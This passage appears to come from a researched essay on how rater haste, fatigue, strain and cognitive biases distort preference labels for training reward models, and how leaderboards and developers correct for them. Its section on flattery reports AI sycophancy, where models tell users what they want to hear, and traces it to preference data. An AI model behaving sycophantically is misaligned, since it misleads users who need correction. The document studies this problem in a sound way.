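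Slow labels can be less accurate than fast ones. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, cite a proof that accuracy rises or falls over time with the amount of evidence a rater requires before deciding. If she grows impatient and settles for less evidence the longer she thinks, her slowest decisions are her least accurate. But they also note that in difficult tasks people's errors are often faster than their correct answers. The basic model, in which evidence starts from zero, can't explain this, so researchers extend it by letting the evidence start from a random point.

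The survey research that Zhang and Conrad review doesn't show that slower answers are better, either. In one study of factual yes-or-no questions, people took longer on the questions they got wrong. In another, people who kept their opinion after hearing a counterargument had given it faster than those who changed their minds.

All of this assumes that a rater's drift stays the same throughout, so that thinking for longer reveals the same preference more clearly. If so, hurrying can weaken a majority but can't reverse it. A rater who picks A 73% of the time when careful might fall to 62% or nearly 50% when rushed, but not to 40%. If hurried raters preferred B and unhurried raters preferred A, noise would not explain the reversal. Either the raters leaned towards B before they started, or something that favors A occurs only to people who keep thinking.

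### Experiments with time pressure

Psychologists have looked for this kind of reversal in moral judgement. In *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011), Suter and Hertwig reported that people with little time were less willing to accept harming one person to save several, but only in dilemmas where the two considerations strongly conflicted. This fitted a popular theory that people reject such harm by instinct and need time to weigh the numbers.

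A larger study did not find the effect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues gave similar dilemmas to over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Neither time pressure nor a distracting memory task changed their moral judgements or how much they gave to charity.

Research on cooperation followed a similar course. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak published *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, which included a game where four people choose how much of their own money to put into a shared pot. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait, which suggested that cooperation comes naturally and selfishness takes thought. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment. The result depended on whom they counted:

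| Who was included | Extra contribution under time pressure |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.4 percentage points |
| Only people who kept to the time limits | +10.4 percentage points |

About two-thirds of the people under time pressure took longer than ten seconds. When they were excluded, the remaining people in that group gave more, but the researchers concluded that the effect probably came from this selection and not from time pressure. Label filters could introduce the same kind of bias, since excluding people by response time alone, regardless of what they chose, produced a large difference in moral behavior that a comparison of the full randomized groups did not support.

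These experiments give developers little reason to think that hurried raters have different moral preferences in general. But they don't rule out differences on particular kinds of question, and raters comparing AI answers often have to check facts, which the dilemmas didn't require.

### If quick and slow answers do differ

Suppose someone has promised to visit a sick friend but could do more good by volunteering elsewhere that day. Raters compare answer A, which advises keeping the promise, with answer B, which advises volunteering. When raters have ten seconds, 60% prefer A, but only 40% do when they have two minutes. If the developer discards the ten-second labels as hasty, the reward model learns to favor volunteering.

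Keeping only the slower labels could be justified if the extra time let raters notice a fact. For example, answer A might say that the friend has no other visitors when the user's question says the opposite. The filter would then require only the assumption that raters want to know what the question says. The developer could test this explanation by telling both the quick and the slow raters about the error. If the gap between their labels closed, the quick labels were mistaken by the raters' own standards.

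If the gap remained, the raters would agree on the facts and still answer differently. Preferring the slow labels would then favour a style of moral thinking that gives more weight to consequences and less to promises. This could be defended on the grounds that people usually take longer over important decisions, and that a considered judgement may take more interests into account. But extra time also lets a rater work out which answer sounds more respectable, or argue herself out of a sound instinct. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan describe economists who use response times to separate instinctive choices from reasoned ones, and others who use them to separate mistakes from deliberate choices. These two distinctions may largely coincide in arithmetic, but treating an instinctive answer as a mistake in ethics is a decision about values.

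The developer could show raters both their quick and slow answers and ask which one they stand by. This is better than deciding for them, but raters would need time to think about the question, so the method favors the slow answer. Asking what changed their minds would be more informative. A rater might report an error, such as having missed a sentence, or a change in her values, such as deciding that promises matter less than she first felt.

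## Fatigue and other states of the rater

Unlike haste, fatigue builds up within one rater over a session or a day, so a developer looks for it by comparing the rater's later labels with her earlier ones. Someone who is careless from the first label is a poor rater for some reason other than fatigue.

Other things change during a session too. Practice makes raters faster and often more accurate. Boredom makes them stop trying, though a different task may cure it without any rest. A rater's standard can also drift while she is still working carefully, for instance because fifty answers have taught her that the one she first called good was only average. A developer would expect roughly these patterns:

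| Cause | Accuracy on factual gold questions | After a break | After a switch to a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Falls | Recovers | Stays low |
| Boredom | Falls | Recovers, perhaps briefly | Recovers |
| Practice | Holds or rises | Mostly lasts | Starts again |
| Drifting standard | Holds | Often lasts | Starts again |

Speed is missing from the table because it separates the causes badly. Tired, bored and practised raters may all get faster.

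### Detecting drift without a right answer

If a platform hands out comparisons in random order, the ones a rater sees in her fourth hour are on average like the ones she saw in her first. If she picks the warmer answer much more often in the fourth hour, then, barring chance, something about her or her circumstances has changed. The developer can learn this without knowing which answer was better in any pair. The test fails if the order is fixed, because the later comparisons may have had better warm answers.

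Averaging all raters together by hour can still mislead. Say a generous rater gives an average score of 70 and works for one hour, while a strict one gives an average of 50 and works for four. The overall average drops from 60 in the first hour to 50 in the fourth, although neither of them changed. Researchers deal with this by using a mixed-effects model, which gives each rater a level of her own:

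score = overall average + rater's usual level + drift × hours worked + remainder

The model treats each rater's usual level as a draw from one normal distribution, which stops it from assigning an extreme level to a rater with only a few labels. The drift then mostly reflects changes within raters. For preference labels, the same equation can predict the log odds that a rater chooses the warmer answer, for example.

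Small drifts take a lot of data to detect. A developer needs about 4,200 independent labels from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 57% in how often raters choose the warmer answer. That is feasible for a workforce but rarely for one person. The measured drift may understate the effect of fatigue, since raters who tire easily may log off early and leave hardier raters to supply the late labels.

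Growing inconsistency is another sign of fatigue that can be measured without knowing the right answers. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) tested for this in an experiment and found no evidence that participants' choices became less consistent in later rounds. This check would detect a tired rater who chooses more randomly, but it could miss one who gradually comes to prefer warmer answers, because her choices may still be consistent within each hour.

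### Raters at Bing

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed several hundred thousand ratings of how well web pages answered a search query. Raters chose from five grades between "bad" and "perfect", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a qualifying test. Microsoft audited them regularly and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training and more incentive to hurry.

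| Finding | Size | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scores varied with the hour of the day | −3.79 to +2.71 points from the average | Change |
| Scores rose during a session | 1.09 points per hour | Change |
| Consecutive scores moved closer together | 0.016 points per label | Change, perhaps lost information |
| Raters sped up | 0.16 seconds per label | Change |
| Later labels tended to match the first one | "Perfect" 47% more common after a first "perfect" | Error |
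| Raters who did more kinds of task in a day missed more gold questions | 0.3% per extra kind of task | Error, if the gold answers are right |
| Scores fell around a religious festival | Almost 1.5 points | Change |

Raters gave their lowest scores between 2 and 6 a.m. and higher ones from morning to early afternoon. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for differences between raters, so it wasn't due only to different people working at night. Competing versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most. If raters scored one version's pages at 3 a.m. and the other's at lunchtime, the difference in timing could determine which version scored higher. But the data can't show whether the night scores were too harsh or the lunchtime scores too generous.

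Thomas and colleagues attribute the rise in scores within sessions to fatigue. Checking a page's expertise and relevance takes effort, and a tired rater may find it easier to assume that the page is adequate. The shorter times and narrower spread fit this account, but they would also fit practice, since a practised rater works faster and makes fewer of the random errors that widen the spread. The researchers think practice is less likely because the scores drifted upwards. They also mention that the interface may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click.

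Scores drifted upward with time worked during the day but downward with time worked overnight. A habit of approving pages with little scrutiny would not explain this difference. A developer who subtracted 1.09 points for every hour worked would increase the drift in the night shift's scores.

The effect of the first label is a clearer case of error. The pages came in random order, so the quality of the first had no bearing on the quality of the next, yet raters whose first label was "bad" went on to use "bad" 9% more often than usual. Consistently strict raters may account for some of this, but their strictness wouldn't explain why the second label was the most likely to match the first, or why the match faded to chance after about ten labels. This is a form of anchoring. Almost anyone would agree that a page doesn't get better because a different page came before it. A developer could discard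 the first ten labels of every session, whatever they were.

The finding on task switching comes from a much larger dataset of over 300 million small tasks. Thomas and colleagues measured error against gold answers, so their error rates are only as accurate as those answers, and they concede that the people who set the answers may have expected too much. Thomas and colleagues also don't claim that switching causes mistakes, since raters may switch because they are doing badly.

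In April 2021, a Bing quality score that normally moved by about 0.1 points a day fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The change came mainly from raters in a few countries. Neither the rating system nor the workload had changed, and the score returned to normal when Microsoft collected more labels. A major religious festival that many people in those countries observe had started as the score dropped. Thomas and colleagues suspect, but can't confirm, that fasting or disrupted routines affected the raters. A filter that dropped the labels from those days and countries would have passed the swap test while mostly removing the judgements of people from one religious background. Thomas and colleagues instead recommend releasing rating tasks for rival systems at the same time and having raters score some items twice, at different times. They also object to calling a rater's tiredness or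 hunger an "error".

Some of these effects would disappear in preference labels. If a tired rater becomes more generous and adds the same amount, c, to her opinion of both answers, then

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so general leniency distorts scores but does not change comparisons. Tiredness can change which answer wins only if it affects the two answers differently, as it might if the rater stops checking facts and one of the answers contains a mistake.

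### The dispute over decision fatigue

Researchers have long disagreed about whether tiredness changes decisions in this way. Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions wears people out until they fall back on easier options. Its best-known evidence is a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, who reported that Israeli judges granted parole in roughly 60% of cases just after a break and in under 10% by the end of a session. They suggested that tired judges stick with the status quo, which keeps the prisoner in jail.

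Critics offered other explanations. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that prisoners with a lawyer were more likely to appear soon after a break. Glöckner argued that a rational judge who aims for a certain session length could produce a similar pattern, because cases that end in release take longer and the judge would avoid starting one just before lunch.

Two of the original researchers have since studied the same setting again with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings and found a weaker decline, from about 60% to around 30%. The decline remained when they looked separately at prisoners with and without lawyers, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length.

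They also had an outcome that can help show whether the late decisions were worse, which preference data usually lacks. Prisoners who were paroled because of their place in the queue were less likely to return to prison. Each extra percentage point in the chance of parole cut the chance of return by about 0.6 points. If parole aims to keep people from returning to prison, many of the late refusals were mistakes. The estimate assumes that a prisoner's place in the queue affected reoffending only through the ruling. Someone who thinks parole should mainly reflect the gravity of the crime could accept the estimate and still defend the refusals.

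The largest recent tests come from health care, and their results are mixed. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions*, studied 262,456 visits to Australian family doctors. They predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more antibiotics, which patients often ask for, and fewer statins, which doctors have to explain and justify. After a doctor had seen 15 more patients, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic were 8.7% higher and the odds of prescribing a statin 21.9% lower, as predicted. But opioid prescriptions showed no trend, and prescriptions for benzodiazepines (sedatives) fell, although the researchers had expected them to rise.

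*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Doctors granted sick leave in 12.4% of visits at 8 a.m. and 8.0% at 4 p.m., while emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections showed no consistent trend. The researchers interpret the changes as signs of fatigue, but sick leave could also be more common in the morning because soldiers who wake up ill may go to the clinic first thing. An increase in sick leave over the day would also have been easy to attribute to fatigue, because signing a note ends a visit quickly.

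Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, designed a test to avoid both problems. They registered their predictions before getting the data, which covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight, which could reflect either fatigue or sicker callers at midnight. To separate the two, the researchers compared nurses on overlapping shifts in the early afternoon, when the phone system assigned callers to them almost at random. Nurses on the morning shift had by then worked for 6.5 hours on average, and those on the afternoon shift for 0.6.

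The tired nurses were not noticeably more likely to choose their own most common rating or to rate calls as more urgent. Comparing calls before and after breaks gave the same result. In all four main tests, the data were over 22 times more probable if fatigue made no difference than if it had the predicted effect. Small effects remain possible. In the shift comparison, urgency ratings rose by an estimated 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the rise could plausibly be as large as about 0.14. A shift this small hardly matters for a medical service, but a reward model can learn from it if it always goes in the same direction.

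A heavier workload can look like fatigue simply because it gives a rater more chances to err. Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, found that 43 hospital doctors did not make more suspect decisions after many days of work in a row. However, the odds of at least one suspect event in a day rose by 10.7% with each additional patient that day. If every patient carried the same fixed risk, one more patient would raise the odds by about 9%, which is nearly all of the observed increase.

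Forecasts provide better evidence of error because later events show whether they were right. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including one on 605,835 earnings forecasts in which analysts were less accurate when they issued many in a day. This result may be the most relevant to raters, since checking facts in AI answers may be more like forecasting earnings than like granting sick leave.

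This evidence is too uneven to justify automatically giving late labels less weight. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) simulated raters whose accuracy fell by 2% or 4% when they were tired, and found that taking tiredness into account when choosing raters reduced labelling errors. This shows how a developer could use such information, but the drop in accuracy was built into the simulation, so a developer should first check whether it occurs in their own raters.

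### Strain that many raters share

Few studies have measured fatigue in people comparing AI answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call the direct evidence limited. Most of the evidence they cite on psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers view violent and abusive material. The same companies often supply both moderators and raters. Raters may also encounter distressing material in the comparisons, for example when a user writes about self-harm.

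Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings at once and put off practical advice. They present this as a hypothesis to test and don't claim to have observed it. Their main argument is that if strain does have such an effect, collecting more labels won't remove it. Let f be the share of labels made under strain, and δ the amount by which strain changes the chance of choosing the validating answer. Then

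observed preference = preference without strain + f × δ

If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of picking a particular answer by 15 percentage points, then a 50% preference for that answer becomes 53%. Averaging doesn't cancel this error because it is systematic, like always picking the longer answer.

The developer may also be overconfident when raters work under the same conditions. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters are in groups of 200, and the labels of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 raters then provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

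Agreement between raters won't reveal the shift, and may make it look like an improvement. Suppose rested raters choose the validating answer 50% of the time and strained raters 70% of the time:

| Pair of raters | Chance that they agree |
|---|---|
| Both rested | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% |
| Both strained | 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% |

A developer who judged quality by agreement would conclude that the strained raters were better. Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same workforce doesn't help, because a model that has learned the shift will predict those labels well.

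Later training can enlarge a small shift. If the rate at which raters prefer the validating answer rises from 50% to 53%, that answer's reward lead grows by about 0.12. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds that the finished model gives that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

To detect a shared shift, the developer has to compare labels made under different conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether labels drift within a session, and whether they change after a rater has seen a higher share of distressing prompts. If the platform assigns those prompts at random, the developer can compare the labels raters give just after one with those they give at other times. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after accounting for topic, model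 version and changes to the guidelines.

Outsiders can't run this test without the raters' records, so the two researchers also plan an audit of finished models. It would use 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how soon and how strongly each model validates the user's feelings. They plan to pilot it on three versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model. A model that is especially validating towards distressed users would fit the hypothesis, but its developer might have wanted it to behave that way. The researchers acknowledge that the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

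### Whether the rested rater is right

Even if we measure a rater's drift accurately, we don't know which of her labels to believe. Suppose she compares direct answers with evasive ones, which hedge and tell the user to consult a professional. In her first hour, she picks the direct answer 45% of the time. By her fourth, she has lost patience with evasion and picks the direct answer 68% of the time.

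The obvious filter would drop her late labels, on the assumption that she was tired. But she has also read many more evasive answers by then. The developer can separate the two causes by varying how many evasive answers raters see early in a session and late in one. The results might look like this:

| | Has seen few evasive answers | Has seen many |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 45% | 65% |
| Fourth hour | 48% | 68% |

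In this example, three hours of work add 3 points and repeated evasive answers add 20. Limiting session length would do little to reduce the larger effect, because a rater who sees many evasive answers in her first hour also loses patience.

Her impatience might be making her labels less reliable. If she has started choosing direct answers without checking whether they are safe, she may approve a dangerous claim about mixing medicines. Factual gold questions can test for this too. If she catches fewer serious errors in direct answers by the fourth hour, that is a good reason to distrust her late labels, regardless of how much evasion a model should be allowed.

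If she still catches them, the case for preferring her early labels is weak. Rawls would set aside judgements made under severe duress, but being fed up with hedging hardly counts as that. Fresh labels have faults too, as the anchoring at Bing shows. A rater who has seen one evasive answer may think it prudent, because she doesn't yet know how it feels to get the same reply to every question. People who use the model every day do know, so her fourth-hour labels may better reflect what they want. Her first-hour labels may be better for people who ask it one medical question a year. The developer can't tell from the timestamps which of these users the model is for, and has to decide.

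## Bias

A judgement is biased when it depends on something it shouldn't. A developer can test whether a feature affects raters' judgements, for example by showing them the same two answers in swapped positions, but the test can't show whether the feature should affect them.

Calling a feature's influence a bias takes a weak assumption in some cases and a strong one in others:

| What moves the rater | What the developer assumes in calling it bias |
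|---|---|
| The answer's side of the screen | An answer is as good on the left as on the right |
| A logical fallacy | The rater wants a conclusion that follows |
| A confident tone | The tone is no guide to whether the answer is right, and has no value of its own |
| Length or formatting | The extra text or layout is no use to the user |
| Agreement with the user | The user should have heard something else |

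### Side of the screen

Almost nobody thinks an answer is better because it appears on the left. Ghafouri and colleagues say a model should not learn the effects of presentation order from its raters, and people with very different values could accept that. The same applies to the order of items in a session, which led raters at Bing to repeat their first label.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a recent case. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two, and the votes leaned towards the model on the left. Arena kept the votes and added a term to the Bradley–Terry model to absorb the lean:

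P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(left) − s(right) + c)))

Here s is a model's strength and c is the advantage of being on the left, which is estimated together with the strengths. If c is 0.3, the left-hand model wins 57% of the votes between two equally strong models. Without c, a model that always appeared on the left would seem 0.3 stronger than it is. Assigning sides at random also removes most of this bias. A model with a true lead of 0.5 would win 69% of the time on the left and 55% on the right, which averages to 62%, the same as if side had no effect.

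In the same votes, models did better when they came from the same company as the model the user had been chatting with. Arena removed this advantage with another term. That correction assumes more, because a user halfway through a conversation may sincerely prefer an answer that continues in the same manner.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also corrects for loading time. Users tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, they were mistaken, since they could judge the whole answer on the screen. But the slower models may also have been better in ways the correction doesn't measure.

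### Errors of logic

In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

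A developer who rejects these labels assumes that the rules of probability hold, which few people would dispute, and that the rater was trying to follow them. But the rater may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case her choice could be correct. The developer can check by rewording the option as "a bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist" and seeing whether the rater still makes the same choice.

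No such proof exists for many of the patterns that psychologists call cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues mention that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and that they favor immediate rewards disproportionately. Someone who turns down an even bet to win or lose $100 may hate losing money, but she has not miscalculated anything. A model that learned from labels without this "bias" might advise her to take bets she would regret.

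### Confidence

Raters trust confident answers too much. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample themselves:

| Instruction to the model | Errors according to crowdworkers | Errors according to the researchers |
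|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most errors, and the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The researchers checked only 300 answers for each type of error and admit their own ratings are not strictly unbiased, but the gap between the errors in the authoritative answers and those the crowdworkers found is wide.

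Screening for inattention would not have helped. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues planted answers to the wrong question, and crowdworkers rated these below the other answer over 97% of the time. The crowdworkers also marked the planted answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Their poor overall impression of these answers seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

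The crowdworkers were instructed to look for false statements, with Wikipedia or Google suggested for checking. A developer can therefore count a missed error as a failure at the assigned task without having any opinion about tone. The overall ratings are harder to criticise. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the crowdworkers' quality scores, and some crowdworkers may like a direct answer because it is easier to act on. A filter that discounted votes for confident answers would remove that preference along with the missed errors.

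Facts can be checked separately, without changing the recorded preferences. Since July 2026, Arena has offered an optional ranking that combines votes with an assessment of factual accuracy, because voters seldom have time to check claims. Arena still has to choose how much weight to give accuracy relative to votes, but the ranking treats a confident answer like any other unless it is wrong. Another option is to ask people to check an answer for a list of errors before they score it. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had done this gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. The list may have helped them notice errors they already cared about, or led them to care about those errors.

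### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A regression on these features predicted the rater's choice 71% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

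In another experiment, crowdworkers read a user's mistaken belief and chose between an answer that argued for it persuasively and one that explained the mistake. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The persuasive argument probably fooled those who chose it, as they had no internet access to check it. It wasn't flattering them, since they did not hold the mistaken belief themselves, so a filter against raters who enjoy flattery would have missed them.

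A vote for agreement is only a problem if the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable:

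| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid and factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid and about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena contains votes from Arena's users, and Community Alignment contains choices by raters in five countries. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When raters favored the more agreeable answer, the user was often right. A filter that discarded every vote for the more agreeable answer would therefore lose many votes for answers that correctly agreed with the user.

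Even a small preference for agreement can matter. In a formal analysis summarised by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Shapira and others found that training pushes a model towards agreement when, among the answers it already gives, the agreeable ones tend to get a higher reward.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers reweight their data so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correcting. Weights that depend only on the user's claim would pass the swap test, but someone must decide which claims are invalid. That is manageable for facts. It is harder when a user says she was right to stop speaking to her brother after one argument, because whether agreeing is flattery depends on what people owe their families. The grader has separate categories for contested and value-based claims, which helps, but it also labels some moral claims as invalid, and the figure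 of 23.4 is reliable only if those labels are.

### Subtracting length and style

On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer that was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. To stop this from deciding the rankings, leaderboards use the same kind of correction as for the side of the screen. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method that Arena introduced in 2024. For each comparison, they calculate the relative difference in length:

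z = (left length − right length) / (left length + right length)

Dividing by the total means that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. They then add z to the Bradley–Terry model, with a coefficient γ that measures how much length helps:

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(left) − s(right) + γz)))

The procedure estimates the strengths and γ together, and the leaderboard ranks the models by strength alone. Suppose models X and Y meet 1,000 times:

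| | Comparisons | X wins |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of equal length | 200 | 50% |
| X's answer is twice as long | 800 | 60% |

X wins 58% of the votes, which gives it a lead of 0.32 in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When X's answer is twice as long, z is 1/3. X has no advantage when the lengths are equal, so the corrected model fits both rows exactly with a γ of 1.22 and no difference in strength, which means that X's whole lead in this model comes from length.

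Li and colleagues also included headers, bold text and lists, but length mattered most. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMArena (now Arena), extended the correction to tone and emoji. Its coefficient for length was about eight times its coefficient for headers. These corrections can change rankings. Scale AI's adjustment for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

A developer can put the same length term into a reward model, then leave it out when scoring new answers. A leaderboard gives each model a single strength, which can't vary with the length of a particular answer, but a reward model reads every answer and can learn to reward length directly. The length term's coefficient, γ, may then stay near zero. To prevent this, the developer could penalise any correlation between reward and length during training, but that would also push the reward model away from rewarding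 anything that tends to make answers longer, such as worked steps in a calculation.

### When the longer answer contains more

Suppose the users in the example asked about the side effects of medicines. In 600 of the 800 comparisons where X's answer was twice as long as Y's, it listed side effects that Y's left out. In the other 200, it repeated itself.

| X's longer answer | Comparisons | X wins |
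|---|---|---|
| Lists more side effects | 600 | 65% |
| Repeats itself | 200 | 45% |
| Both kinds together | 800 | 60% |

The raters disliked padding and liked information. Because the regression doesn't include a measure of information, it attributes their choices to a preference for length, and the correction subtracts 0.41 from X's lead in each of the 800 comparisons. This lowers the expected vote for the informative answers from 65% to 55%. If the developer had recorded which answers contained more side effects, the regression would have estimated the effect of length alone at −0.20 and the effect of the extra information at +0.82. The ordinary correction therefore assumes the raters liked length when they disliked it, and it removes part of their real preference for knowing about side effects.

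This correction does not filter out individual labels, and it counts votes for long and short answers equally. Values enter through the choice of what to subtract. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is partly a matter of interpretation, and that length may go together with quality, as when an answer explains its reasoning. They hope to run randomised trials. A trial could add either padding or information to the same answer, which would show the developer what raters were responding to.

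The right correction can also depend on the task. In August 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site stopped correcting for style when ranking answers based on web searches, because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. Tone raises the same difficulty. Arena found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. A correction for tone would treat those users' votes as partly a reaction to style, even though the insults were what they wanted.

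### Lowering β for biased choices

Horter and colleagues take a different approach, which deals with each label separately. An AI model acts as a judge. It reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, then estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's rationality parameter becomes

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

β is one half when D equals the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a suspicious choice with a D of 0.8 gets a β of 0.05, and one with a D of 0.2 gets 0.95. Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4 on their larger dataset, so β falls from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which is close to deleting every label with a D above a cut-off.

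Suppose three raters give the biased answer to the Linda problem and one gives the right answer. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. If the judge gives the biased choices a D of 0.8 and the right one a D of 0.2, the reward model using the values of β above scores the right answer 2.6 points higher, because the one right label now counts for more than the three biased ones.

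The researchers tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases, after the researchers left out stereotyping because they considered it a social bias rather than a cognitive one. They turned each question into a choice between the correct or least biased answer and a biased one. They simulated the labels rather than collecting them from human raters, usually with three votes for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer.

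ChatGPT 5.2 judged the BRU labels, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, judged those from CogBias. For some biases, Mistral gave the unbiased choice the higher score, so Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to decide where to reverse its scores. After this calibration, the biased choice had the higher score in 82% of pairs.

A reward model trained on the adjusted labels was used to train a language model, which was then tested on how often it chose the correct answer. Before this training, the language model scored 42.4% on CogBias.

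| Biased labels per correct label | Score with β fixed at 1 | Score with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the model learned the biased answers almost perfectly. Setting β to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did not help, because a fixed β only rescales the rewards. On BRU, the adjusted method scored 49.2%, compared with about 10% for a fixed β. It also scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but with only 21 test questions, that difference could be chance. Training on CogBias did not significantly change the model's score on a separate test of truthfulness.

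The method depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. Scores rose by more than 80 points over the fixed β for the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where its accuracy was below 55%.

The rule fails the swap test by design. If the rater had made the opposite choice on the Linda problem, her β would have been 0.95 instead of 0.05. Horter and colleagues defend this by arguing that someone who resists a tempting fallacy has given an especially useful label, which a filter on the question alone would discard. They also tried a version that based β only on whether the question was likely to provoke a bias. It scored 9.4% on BRU, no better than a fixed β, because lowering β equally for both answers to a question leaves the three-to-one majority in place.

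### What is missing on value questions

The judge did not learn from correct answers, but Horter and colleagues needed them to build the pairs, choose k and θ, reverse the judge's scores and measure success. This is not a problem when the answers are known. On a question of values, the developer would have to replace the correct answers with a view of what people ought to prefer.

Take the earlier example of someone who has promised to visit a sick friend but could do more good by volunteering. Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer the answer that advises keeping the promise. An AI judge might suspect them of scope insensitivity, which means giving too little weight to the number of people affected, and which Horter and colleagues list among the biases that can distort preferences. Another judge might suspect the other 25 of overconfidence about how much good they would do. If either judge gives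 the choices it suspects a D of 0.8 and the rest a D of 0.2, the same 100 labels lead to very different rewards:

| Choices that the judge suspects | Answer with the higher reward | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| None (β fixed at 1) | Keep the promise | 1.1 |
| Keeping the promise | Volunteer | 2.6 |
| Volunteering | Keep the promise | 4.9 |

Calibration can't determine which judge is right. Whoever annotated the 20 examples would decide that, as with the "clean" labels in Pan and colleagues' method. Testing the finished model against the same person's answers would then make the method look successful either way.

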